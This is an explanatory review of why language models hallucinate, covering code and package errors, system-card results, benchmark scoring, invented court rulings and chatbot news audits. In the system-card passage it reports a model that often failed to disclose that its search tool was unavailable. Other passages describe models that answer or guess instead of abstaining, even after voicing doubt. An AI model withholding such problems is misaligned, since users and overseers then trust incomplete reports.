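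Most of the prompts asked for a single fact about a single name. A chatbot writing a long answer may have to choose many times whether to answer or abstain, and one that reasons first may detect an error before it answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also two years old, and the 2026 tests of hallucination neurons used models with at most 8 billion parameters. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) points out that earlier research had detected signals related to abstention but had not established which components determine whether a model answers or abstains.

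## Errors in generated code

Generated code is useful for studying the causes of hallucination because a computer can check much of it without a person having to judge whether it is correct. Researchers can run a program to see whether it works, and they can look up a package (a reusable bundle of code) in a public registry to see whether it exists. The main registries are PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust.

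Running generated code does not expose every hallucination. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models programming tasks that mostly had no solution, such as using a package that does not exist. Of the 2,542 hallucinated responses, 47 percent installed, imported or called something nonexistent, which a computer would report as an error. Another 43 percent could run, and their only errors were false claims in a comment, a function name or the explanation.

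A registry lookup can also miss an error. One model recommended the package pywfm for reading oscilloscope files. PyPI has a package called pywfm, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

### Sorting errors by hand

A failed test shows that a program is wrong but not why, so two teams read thousands of generated programs and sorted the errors into categories. For *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six models each write ten versions of 230 Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real projects, for a total of 13,800 programs. For *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024, revised January 2026) used the same functions, 230 more in Java, and 164 short exercises from the HumanEval benchmark. Five models each wrote one answer to each task, and 36 percent of the resulting 3,120 programs contained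 at least one hallucination. The table gives each category's share of the hallucinations that each team found.

| What the code conflicts with | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| General knowledge, such as how a library works | 31.9% | 34.9%, including knowledge of the project |
| The project the code belongs to | 24.6% | No separate category |
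| Other parts of the generated code | No separate category | 25.5% |

The similar percentages in the top row are based on different definitions. Zhang and colleagues count insecure, slow or badly styled code as conflicting with the request, even if the user did not mention security or speed, whereas Liu and colleagues count only direct contradictions. In one of their examples, the task gives 3 as the second number in a sequence but the program uses 1, which is a hallucination. Another program uses the right number but tries to read an item it has not yet computed, which is an ordinary bug. Under Miranda-Pena and colleagues' narrower definition of code hallucination, using the wrong number would probably be a bug too.

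The teams also classify similar errors differently. Zhang and colleagues count the use of an undefined variable as a conflict with the project, while Liu and colleagues count it as an inconsistency within the code.

Test scores cannot be used to count hallucinations as Liu and colleagues define them. Of the 1,962 programs that failed their tests, 899 contained no hallucination, and 71 programs passed despite containing one.

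### From categories to causes

Zhang and colleagues propose four factors behind the errors:

- poor training data, such as insecure or outdated code
- failure to understand what the user wants
- missing or outdated knowledge
- lack of access to the rest of the project

*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* supports these factors with examples and earlier research but does not test them separately. For instance, one model used an unsafe function to load a file. The researchers suggest it learned this from unsafe code in its training text, but they did not search that text. A published review of the same title praises the study's classification of errors but calls its discussion of causes "much more speculative" and not directly related to the analysis.

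The study's last experiment could in principle answer this criticism. For each task, a program searched the project for the ten pieces of code most similar to the task description and added them to the prompt. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant material before the model answers. The researchers excluded the reference solution and the code after it. The share of programs that passed their tests rose for all six models by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The smallest gain equals two more tasks out of 230. The best model, ChatGPT, improved from 10.4 to 12.6 percent.

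The experiment does not settle what causes the errors, because Zhang and colleagues counted passed tests and did not sort the errors again. A survey, *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025), describes the result as a modest reduction in hallucinations, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure hallucinations. The added code could also have helped by supplying the name of a function, making the request clearer or showing the model a similar solution to imitate. Testing the four factors would require changing them one at a time.

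Liu and colleagues also had annotators label the likely cause of each hallucination. They attributed 1.9 percent to ambiguous or incomplete requests, 26.2 percent to missing specialised knowledge and 80.9 percent to the model. The figures add up to more than 100 because a hallucination could have several causes. The last figure is less informative than it seems because annotators chose the model whenever they saw no obvious flaw in the prompt. The category therefore combines poor training data, small model size, network design and anything else they could not identify.

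The team did sort errors again after adding retrieved code to the prompts, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 144 of the Python project tasks. The number of programs with hallucinations fell from 62 to 29, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 14.8 to 26.5 percent on the full set of 230. If retrieval worked mainly by supplying missing facts, knowledge errors should have fallen the most. Instead, all three categories fell by similar proportions:

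- conflicts with the request, from 38 to 17
- inconsistencies within the code, from 7 to 3
- knowledge errors, from 21 to 9

This suggests that the retrieved code helped in some general way, perhaps by giving the model something to imitate. In an example from the paper, the project contained a similar function with largely the same logic as the solution. Alternatively, the categories may not correspond well to causes, so that a model that lacks a fact about the project also misreads the request.

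On the short exercises, however, asking the same small model to restate the request before writing code reduced hallucinations but made the code worse overall. In a sample of 115, the number of programs with hallucinations fell from 30 to 16. On the full set of exercises, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 61.6 to 54.3 percent. All 17 programs that had worked before and now failed had originally been free of hallucinations.

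### Invented packages

Package names give cleaner evidence about missing knowledge because public lists show which packages exist. Researchers call an invented package a "package hallucination", and *PackMonitor* (2026) also applies the term to packages that exist only for another programming language.

Spracklen and colleagues made the best-known measurements, analysing 576,000 Python and JavaScript programs generated by 16 models. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those named by open models were invented, according to *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* in Communications of the ACM. Invented names are a security risk because an attacker can publish a malicious package under one for developers to install.

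Spracklen attributes the errors partly to models writing one token at a time. Suppose a registry contains only two packages whose names start with "json", json-lite and json-tools. A model that writes "json-" can still finish with a real name. If it then writes "fast", no ending can produce a real name, but the model has to continue. Each token may have been likely given the ones before it, even though the whole name is wrong.

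This describes how a false name can arise, but not why the model produced "fast" rather than "lite". Blocking every token that cannot lead to a registered name would prevent invented names, but it would not supply the missing knowledge, so the model might still name a real package that does not do the job.

Larger models usually invent a smaller share of the package names they generate. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four languages and found that the larger models in each family had hallucination rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than the smaller ones. The table shows its results for two DeepSeek models.

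| Language | Invented share, 1.3 billion parameters | Invented share, 6.7 billion parameters | Invented packages per prompt, 1.3 billion | Invented packages per prompt, 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 35.6% | 12.6% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| JavaScript | 30.0% | 10.2% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Ruby | 40.8% | 24.4% | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Rust | 49.1% | 44.8% | 0.87 | 0.89 |

In Ruby, the larger model had a lower rate of invented package names but produced more than twice as many of them, because it named about four times as many packages. In Rust, it was hardly better by either measure.

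Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave six models 2,794 Rust tasks and extracted 48,494 references to crates, of which 22.2 percent were not on their list of real crates. The rates ranged from 16.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9 percent for Claude 4 Opus. In further tests, neither model size nor temperature had a significant effect. The researchers suggest that models have seen too little Rust for extra size to help. One large collection of code has about 40 gigabytes of Rust, compared with 190 of Python and 480 of JavaScript.

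These figures probably overstate how often models invent crates, because the researchers found that 45 percent of the supposed hallucinations were real modules (sections of a crate) that the models had referred to incorrectly. The most frequent was "thread", a module in Rust's standard library.

Some of those references may have been correct. A Rust program can import the thread module and then write "thread::spawn", but the researchers' extraction rules treat a word before a double colon as a possible crate name. Other names on their list of the ten most frequent hallucinations, such as "thashset" and "tu32", look like the Rust types HashSet and u32 with a stray "t" in front. If the extraction program made the same mistakes with every model's code, those mistakes would make the models look more alike than they are and could hide an effect of size or temperature.

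Zheng and colleagues also tried adding five relevant crate names and a list of standard modules to each prompt. This lowered the rate by 1.9 points in one model and 1.0 in another, and raised it by 0.3 in a third. Such small changes are evidence against the idea that showing models some real names is enough to prevent these errors, but the counting problem makes the results hard to interpret.

### When the user names a package that does not exist

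Dasu and colleagues reversed the usual test by putting the invented name in the request. One prompt asked for code using dotenv-vault-lite, an npm package that does not exist, and 16 of the 17 models wrote code for it as if it did. The experiment therefore measures whether models notice a false name, not how often they would invent one.

Across all 270 impossible requests, the models hallucinated 54 percent of the time and refused 31 percent. The remaining responses were acceptable, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a sample. The table gives the hallucination rate by the registry or language of the false name.

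| What the prompt invented | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI package (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Java library feature | 33% | 15% |

The amount of training text does not explain this order. JavaScript is much more common than Rust in the code collection that Zheng and colleagues cite, but it has the highest rate here. In the DeepSeek comparison, where the models chose the packages themselves, JavaScript had the lowest rate. A model can therefore be fairly good at naming real packages and still fail to detect a false one.

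The differences between registries may also come from the names. The benchmark had only twelve prompts with invented npm packages and ten with invented crates, and some names may sound more believable than others. A fairer comparison would use the same invented names for every registry.

The models handled obvious mistakes much better, hallucinating on only 14 percent of prompts that misspelled a real package name. A plausible new name is harder to reject because a package missing from the training text may still exist. Somebody could have published it last week, or the text could have omitted it. Without access to the registry, the model would have to say that it does not recognise the name.

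In 19 percent of hallucinated responses, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then supplied the code anyway, so it could have been more cautious in those cases. The models were not too cautious on solvable requests, wrongly refusing only one of 1,547. These errors combine missing knowledge with a tendency to answer, which fits the experiments on abstention in ordinary questions.

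On impossible tasks, larger models hallucinated less than smaller ones, but the difference was smaller when the request named plausible but nonexistent packages and features. On those requests, the hallucination rate was 88 percent for models with at most 7 billion parameters and 61 percent for those with at least 80 billion. On requests that contradicted mathematics or themselves, the rates were 84 and 32 percent. The researchers ran the smaller models in a compressed form and the larger ones at full precision, so size was not the only difference. All 17 models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights, and the results may not apply to leading commercial systems.

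### Outdated interfaces

Generated code may use a function or argument that never existed, or one that a library no longer supports. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model wrote `datetime.timedelta(year=1)` to represent one year. Python's `timedelta` accepts days and weeks but has never accepted years, so outdated training text cannot fully explain the error. But if a function worked in an earlier version of a library, the model may have learned to use it from old code.

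For each failed call, researchers could tell these cases apart by running the program with older versions of the library and recording whether it works in any of them. This would be like checking whether a wrong answer about a company's chief executive had once been right.

The annotation studies do not separate errors caused by outdated knowledge from other errors. In Zhang and colleagues' study, misused library functions account for 20.4 percent of the hallucinations, but this category combines outdated functions with wrong parameters, missing checks and poor error handling. Conflicts with the software environment, which include version differences, account for 0.9 percent.

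*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) is a benchmark for this problem. It gives a model a task, some starting code and the required versions of Python libraries, then runs the model's program on hidden tests to check whether it works with those versions. A wrong call therefore cannot result from the model not being told the version, but it may result from outdated or missing knowledge of the library, or from an ordinary programming mistake.

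Researchers could isolate the effect of version changes by pairing tasks that differ only in the version number. If a model writes correct code for the old version but uses the same code for the new one, its knowledge is probably out of date. If it fails on both, it may not have learned the function at all. It may also know how to write the code for both versions but ignore the version number, which researchers could check by asking about the change in a separate conversation.

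*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) lists version inconsistencies as a cause in the software environment, separate from training data, but the two are hard to separate in practice. A function call can work with one version of a library and fail with another, and the model's training may explain why it generated that call.

### Missing project context

A model cannot learn the names of functions in a company's private code from public training text. Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Communications of the ACM that hallucinations are much more likely in private projects because models have not seen the code. The same problem can arise in public projects if the prompt leaves out relevant files. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of popular Java and Python projects in which more than 70 percent of functions depended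 on code elsewhere.

One task required a function called `generate_default_observer_schema_dict`. The model instead called `generate_default_schema`, which did not exist in the project. The invented name is a sensible guess. A human programmer who had not seen the project could have made the same guess, but would normally look up the name or ask.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They found about 21 hallucinations per 100 programs for the self-contained exercises, compared with 39 for the Python project functions and 51 for the Java ones. The prompts for project functions described the task but left out the surrounding code, so the model often had to guess the names of variables and functions. The comparison doesn't prove the explanation, because the project tasks also differed in difficulty and subject.

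DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest hallucinations of the models in the study, but the highest proportion of errors about libraries and projects. This makes sense if reasoning helped it follow instructions but could not supply names it had never seen. However, the model differed from the others in size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

A more direct approach is to supply the missing name. Pradel and Aryaz Eghbali developed De-Hallucinator, which searches the project for real functions with names similar to the one the model invented, adds them to the prompt and asks the model to try again. In the example above, a search for generate_default_schema might find the longer, correct name. Communications of the ACM reports that the tool significantly improved code completion and test writing in Python and JavaScript.

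The method works only if the invented name resembles the real one, so its success suggests that models often identify the kind of function needed but get its exact name wrong. Some programs might improve simply because the model got another chance. To show that the name made the difference, researchers would need to compare the method with a second attempt that included unrelated functions from the same project.

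### Ambiguous requests

A programming task can also have several correct interpretations. Liu and colleagues give the example of a request to merge two lists of numbers. Given [1, 2] and [3, 4], one program might join the lists to give [1, 2, 3, 4], and another might add the corresponding numbers to give [4, 6]. As with ambiguous factual questions, a test that accepts only one of these results will mark the other wrong.

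Their annotators attributed 1.9 percent of hallucinations to ambiguous or incomplete requests. This figure probably doesn't reflect everyday use, because many benchmark tasks include a detailed description and examples of the expected output, whereas users may write a single sentence. Annotators could also see the reference solution, which may have made the requests seem clearer than they were.

The team tested this cause by rewriting the four exercises in which they thought ambiguity had led the 1.3-billion-parameter model to hallucinate. Three of the four new programs contained no hallucination, which fits the proposed cause, but four tasks are too few to support much of a conclusion. The researchers also did not rewrite clear prompts for comparison, so any change in wording might have had a similar effect.

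Code generated from complex prompts had more errors than code generated from simple ones. The annotators rated a prompt as more complex if they had to read it repeatedly, if it required several steps of reasoning, or if it required specialised knowledge. The ratings therefore mix the clarity of a request with the difficulty of the task, so the additional errors may not be due to unclear requests.

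Researchers could also look for ambiguity in a request by having a model write many programs for it and running them on the same input. If half return [1, 2, 3, 4] and half return [4, 6], the request probably has two readings. Matching results would not prove that the request is clear, because the model might choose the same reading every time. Bugs could also make the results differ, so a person would still have to check whether each result fits the request.

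### One wrong call with several possible causes

Suppose a user asks a model to "add this row to sales" in a Python project that uses version 2 of pandas, a library for working with tables. The model writes sales.append(row), and the program stops with an error. Pandas tables had an append function until version 2.0 removed it, and Python's ordinary lists still have one.

Any of the following causes would produce the same error message. To identify the cause, a researcher could add one piece of information at a time and run each new program.

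| Possible cause | What led to the wrong call | Added information that should correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing project context | The model can write code for either version but does not know which one the project uses | The version number |
| Ambiguous request | The model takes "sales" to be a list | A statement that "sales" is a pandas table |
| Outdated knowledge | The model has learned the old function but not its replacement | Documentation for version 2 |
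| Missing knowledge | The model has learned little about pandas and guesses a common function name | Documentation for version 2 |
| Shortcut learning | The model links adding an item with the word "append", even when it has information to the contrary | Possibly none of the above |

The table does not separate outdated knowledge from missing knowledge, because documentation should correct both. Another test could ask the model to use other functions from the old version of pandas, preferably ones without a similar name elsewhere in Python. Success would suggest that the model's knowledge of pandas is out of date, while failure would suggest that it never learned much about the library.

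To test for shortcut learning, the researcher could invent a library in which the function for adding a row is called `insert_record`, and include its documentation in the prompt. The model could not have learned an older version of this library, so if it still wrote `append`, habit would be a better explanation than missing information.

Each test should also have a version that adds irrelevant text of the same length, since any change to a prompt can change the answer. Measuring how common each cause is would take many such tasks, and some errors would disappear only after two additions to the prompt. A model might stop using the old function only when given both the version number and the documentation.

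Retrieving code from the project is a useful remedy but a poor test of causes. A retrieved file that correctly adds a row to "sales" would show that "sales" is a table, which version of pandas the project uses, and what replaced the old function. The model would then probably write the right code, but its success would be consistent with almost every row in the table of causes.

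## Errors reported from systems in use

Most of the experiments so far left out parts of the products people use, such as web search and the later stages of training. Developers, courts and auditors publish records of errors from these products. The records show which errors reach users, but they are weaker evidence of why the errors happen, because nobody held the other possible causes fixed.

### Developers' own tests

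Developers often release a model with a system card, a document about its training and test results. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from April 2025, OpenAI compared them with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The table shows the results as reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), plus one calculated column. Willison noted that OpenAI did not seem to have shared further details of the test.

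| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones. The last column fits this explanation if both rates are shares of all questions and the remaining responses are abstentions. In that case, o3 answered 92 percent of the questions and o1 answered 63 percent. Correct answers account for 12 points of the 29-point difference, and wrong answers account for 17.

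These totals do not prove that o3 was guessing, because it could also have missed some questions that o1 answered correctly. Only a question-by-question comparison would show whether it did. OpenAI found the effect to be minor on SimpleQA and wrote that the cause needed more research.

Later results depend heavily on what developers count. According to AIgazine, a news site that summarised OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, 0.8 percent of that model's claims were wrong, but 5.8 percent of its responses contained a major error. The figures were 1.1 and 7.3 percent for GPT-5, and 1.5 and 8.8 percent for GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 did worse than the older GPT-5 on both measures. These rates can't be compared with the 33 percent on PersonQA because the prompts imitated ordinary ChatGPT use.

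OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. The difference was largest when the models did little reasoning. OpenAI expects error rates to be much higher on these conversations than in normal use.

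The comparison may also favour Astra. If Sol wrote some of the flagged answers, the choice of questions made Sol look worse, just as filtering made GPT-3 look worse in TruthfulQA. Users flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably misses many invented details about obscure subjects.

Even if the whole improvement is real, it is not evidence for any particular cause, because OpenAI changed several things between the two models, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and describes the training text only as "diverse datasets". Anthropic also reports progress. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, that model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty.

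### Turning web search on and off

A more informative test would be to ask a product the same questions with web search off and then on. The model's weights stay the same, so the drop in errors is an estimate of how many came from knowledge that was missing, outdated or hard to recall.

The estimate can mislead if researchers compare only total errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong without search and 120 wrong with it. Search may have corrected 220 answers and made 40 correct answers wrong by turning up pages with false information, a net drop of 180. Researchers also need to count abstentions, because search can make a chatbot more willing to answer.

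The 120 remaining errors would need another explanation, and the retrieved pages would help to find it:

- If no page contained the answer, the chatbot still lacked the knowledge.
- If a page contained the false claim, the chatbot may have copied it.
- If a page contained the right answer, the chatbot missed it or favoured its parametric knowledge.
- If the pages supported several answers, the question may have been ambiguous.

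The hallucination section of OpenAI's Astra card does not include this comparison. The nearest evidence comes from legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. Retrieval therefore does not eliminate hallucinations, but these rates alone do not show how many it prevented.

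OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning level, Sol failed to mention in its final message that search was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. Neither model could search, so the lack of search cannot explain the difference. The test measured whether the models disclosed the problem, not whether their answers were false.

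### Accuracy and guessing in AA-Omniscience

Tests without search show what models do when their parametric knowledge doesn't cover a question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company later removed questions that had become too easy and reported results for the new version in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version has 3,000 questions, which models answer once each, in their own words and without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

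The company defines

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted),

where each term is a number of responses. Correct answers do not appear in the formula, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. A separate net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22 percent of the questions, out of the 32 percent it did not answer correctly. That makes its hallucination rate about 22/32, or 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. If its accuracy is a, then

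a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54,

so a is about 0.59. The table compares the two models, using values calculated from the rounded scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable gave about 9 more correct answers and 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Carbon. If the two models had learned the same facts, this would mean that Fable also answered questions it had only about a one-in-three chance of getting right. Answering improves the expected net score only when that chance is above one in two.

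But the models have probably not learned the same facts. A model may also answer wrongly without guessing, because it gives a high probability to a misconception it learned in training. And the hallucination rate can rise without any new errors if it is measured as the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had skipped, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67 percent.

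Kalai and colleagues argue that popular leaderboards reward guessing, but this one now discourages some of it. In the company's overall index, accuracy counts for 10 percent and one minus the hallucination rate for 5 percent. Take a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. If it answers one more question, with a probability q of being right, the expected change in its index is

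0.10q − 0.05 × (1 − q) × 100/40,

in percentage points. This is positive only if q is above 56 percent. Whether developers have changed their training in response is a separate question, which the scores cannot answer.

A company's models can rise or fall in the rankings quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. By April 2026, a version of Grok had the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis had measured, at 17 percent. The lowest is now 4 percent, for Gemini 4 Argon, but the questions have changed, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

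### Invented court rulings

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions that found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company.

One of the earliest reported cases is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six rulings that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted what they claimed were copies of the rulings, but ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations.

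Several causes could explain the invented rulings. Many real rulings are probably rare in training text, so a model may not have learned which ones exist. Charlotin told AFP that legal citations are easy to imitate because they always have the same format (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Invented package names have a similar explanation. Training may also have taught the model to answer rather than abstain. If the lawyers asked ChatGPT for the text of a ruling it had invented, their request also had the false premise that the ruling existed. Each of these causes could produce the same convincing but nonexistent case, and the court's decision was about the lawyers' conduct, not the model.

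Outdated knowledge seems to play a small part at first sight. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives approximate totals from the database for July:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Invented rulings | 1,500 |
| Misrepresented rulings | 750 |
| False quotations | 500 |
| Outdated advice | More than 30 |
| Repealed laws | More than 15 |

Counts of AI errors in court filings partly reflect which errors are easiest to trace to a chatbot. Anyone can look up a cited ruling and find that it does not exist. A court has less reason to suspect AI when a lawyer cites a repealed law, because that may look like an ordinary mistake.

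In other cases, it is unclear whether the model lacked a source or misread one. In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and submitted the result without checking it. The judge found seven quotations that misrepresented the rulings or did not appear in them. If Claude had no access to the rulings, missing knowledge would explain the errors. If the lawyer had supplied the rulings, these would be faithfulness errors, possibly caused by problems with long inputs.

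A clerk in Mississippi used AI to draft a court order that misidentified the parties and quoted invented passages of legislation, according to *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) by the law firm Dechert. The parties' names would have been in the court's file, but Dechert does not say whether the clerk gave that file to the model, so the same uncertainty applies here.

Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Without knowing how many people use each tool, we can't tell from the number of entries whether specialised tools are more reliable, as The Straits Times reports the data suggest.

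American entries on the list involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. This growth does not show that models are getting worse, because more lawyers may be using AI and more judges may be checking citations. Nobody has counted the AI-assisted documents that contained no invented rulings.

### False news claims

In its news audits, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asks chatbots about a fixed set of false claims spreading online. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero.

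NewsGuard attributes the increase in false answers to web search, which made chatbots more willing to answer but exposed them to unreliable pages. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69 percent of prompts and gave false answers to 18 percent, so about 26 percent of their answers were false. If that share had stayed the same when they began to answer every prompt, the overall rate would have risen from 18 to 26 percent. Greater willingness to answer could therefore account for about 8 of the 17 additional percentage points. The other 9 would have to come from a higher share of false answers among those given.

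False pages could explain that higher share, but the chatbots may also have begun answering the hardest questions after previously declining them. The models and the news had changed too. The increase varied by chatbot. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7 to 17 percent while Claude's stayed the same. Mistral's remained at 37 percent, according to Euronews (2025).

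Some chatbots cited sites run by Russian influence operations, which is better evidence that search contributed to those errors. For recent events, a chatbot may have learned nothing in training that it could use to check such a page. NewsGuard (2025) also found that reliable reports on breaking news were often scarce or appeared after the false claims. When a chatbot cites no source, the error could instead come from its training text or from accepting a false premise in the question.

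The rate was lower in January 2026, when 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little more than 28 percent of the time in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). But the audit used only ten claims, so a different selection could easily have changed the result. Because all ten were false, the audit also does not measure how often chatbots are wrong about news in general.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with web search and judged that the chatbots had done surprisingly well, although their failure rates were in a similar range to those found by earlier audits of some of the same products.

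### Repeating an error to find its cause

A researcher could trace the cause of an invented ruling or a repeated false news story the same way as that of a wrong function call, by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the prompt. This would require the full conversation, the exact model version and any pages the model had retrieved.

Court decisions rarely include all of these, and companies keep changing their products. NPR reports that some of the responses in its test had already changed, and that DuckDuckGo, a search company, corrects answers "continuously". OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its results for older models may come from later versions than those first released. A researcher who fails to reproduce an error may therefore be testing a different system from the one that produced it.

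Even a complete record of a conversation does not include the model's training text. Unless the developer discloses that text, a researcher cannot count how often it mentions a real ruling or repeats a false claim.
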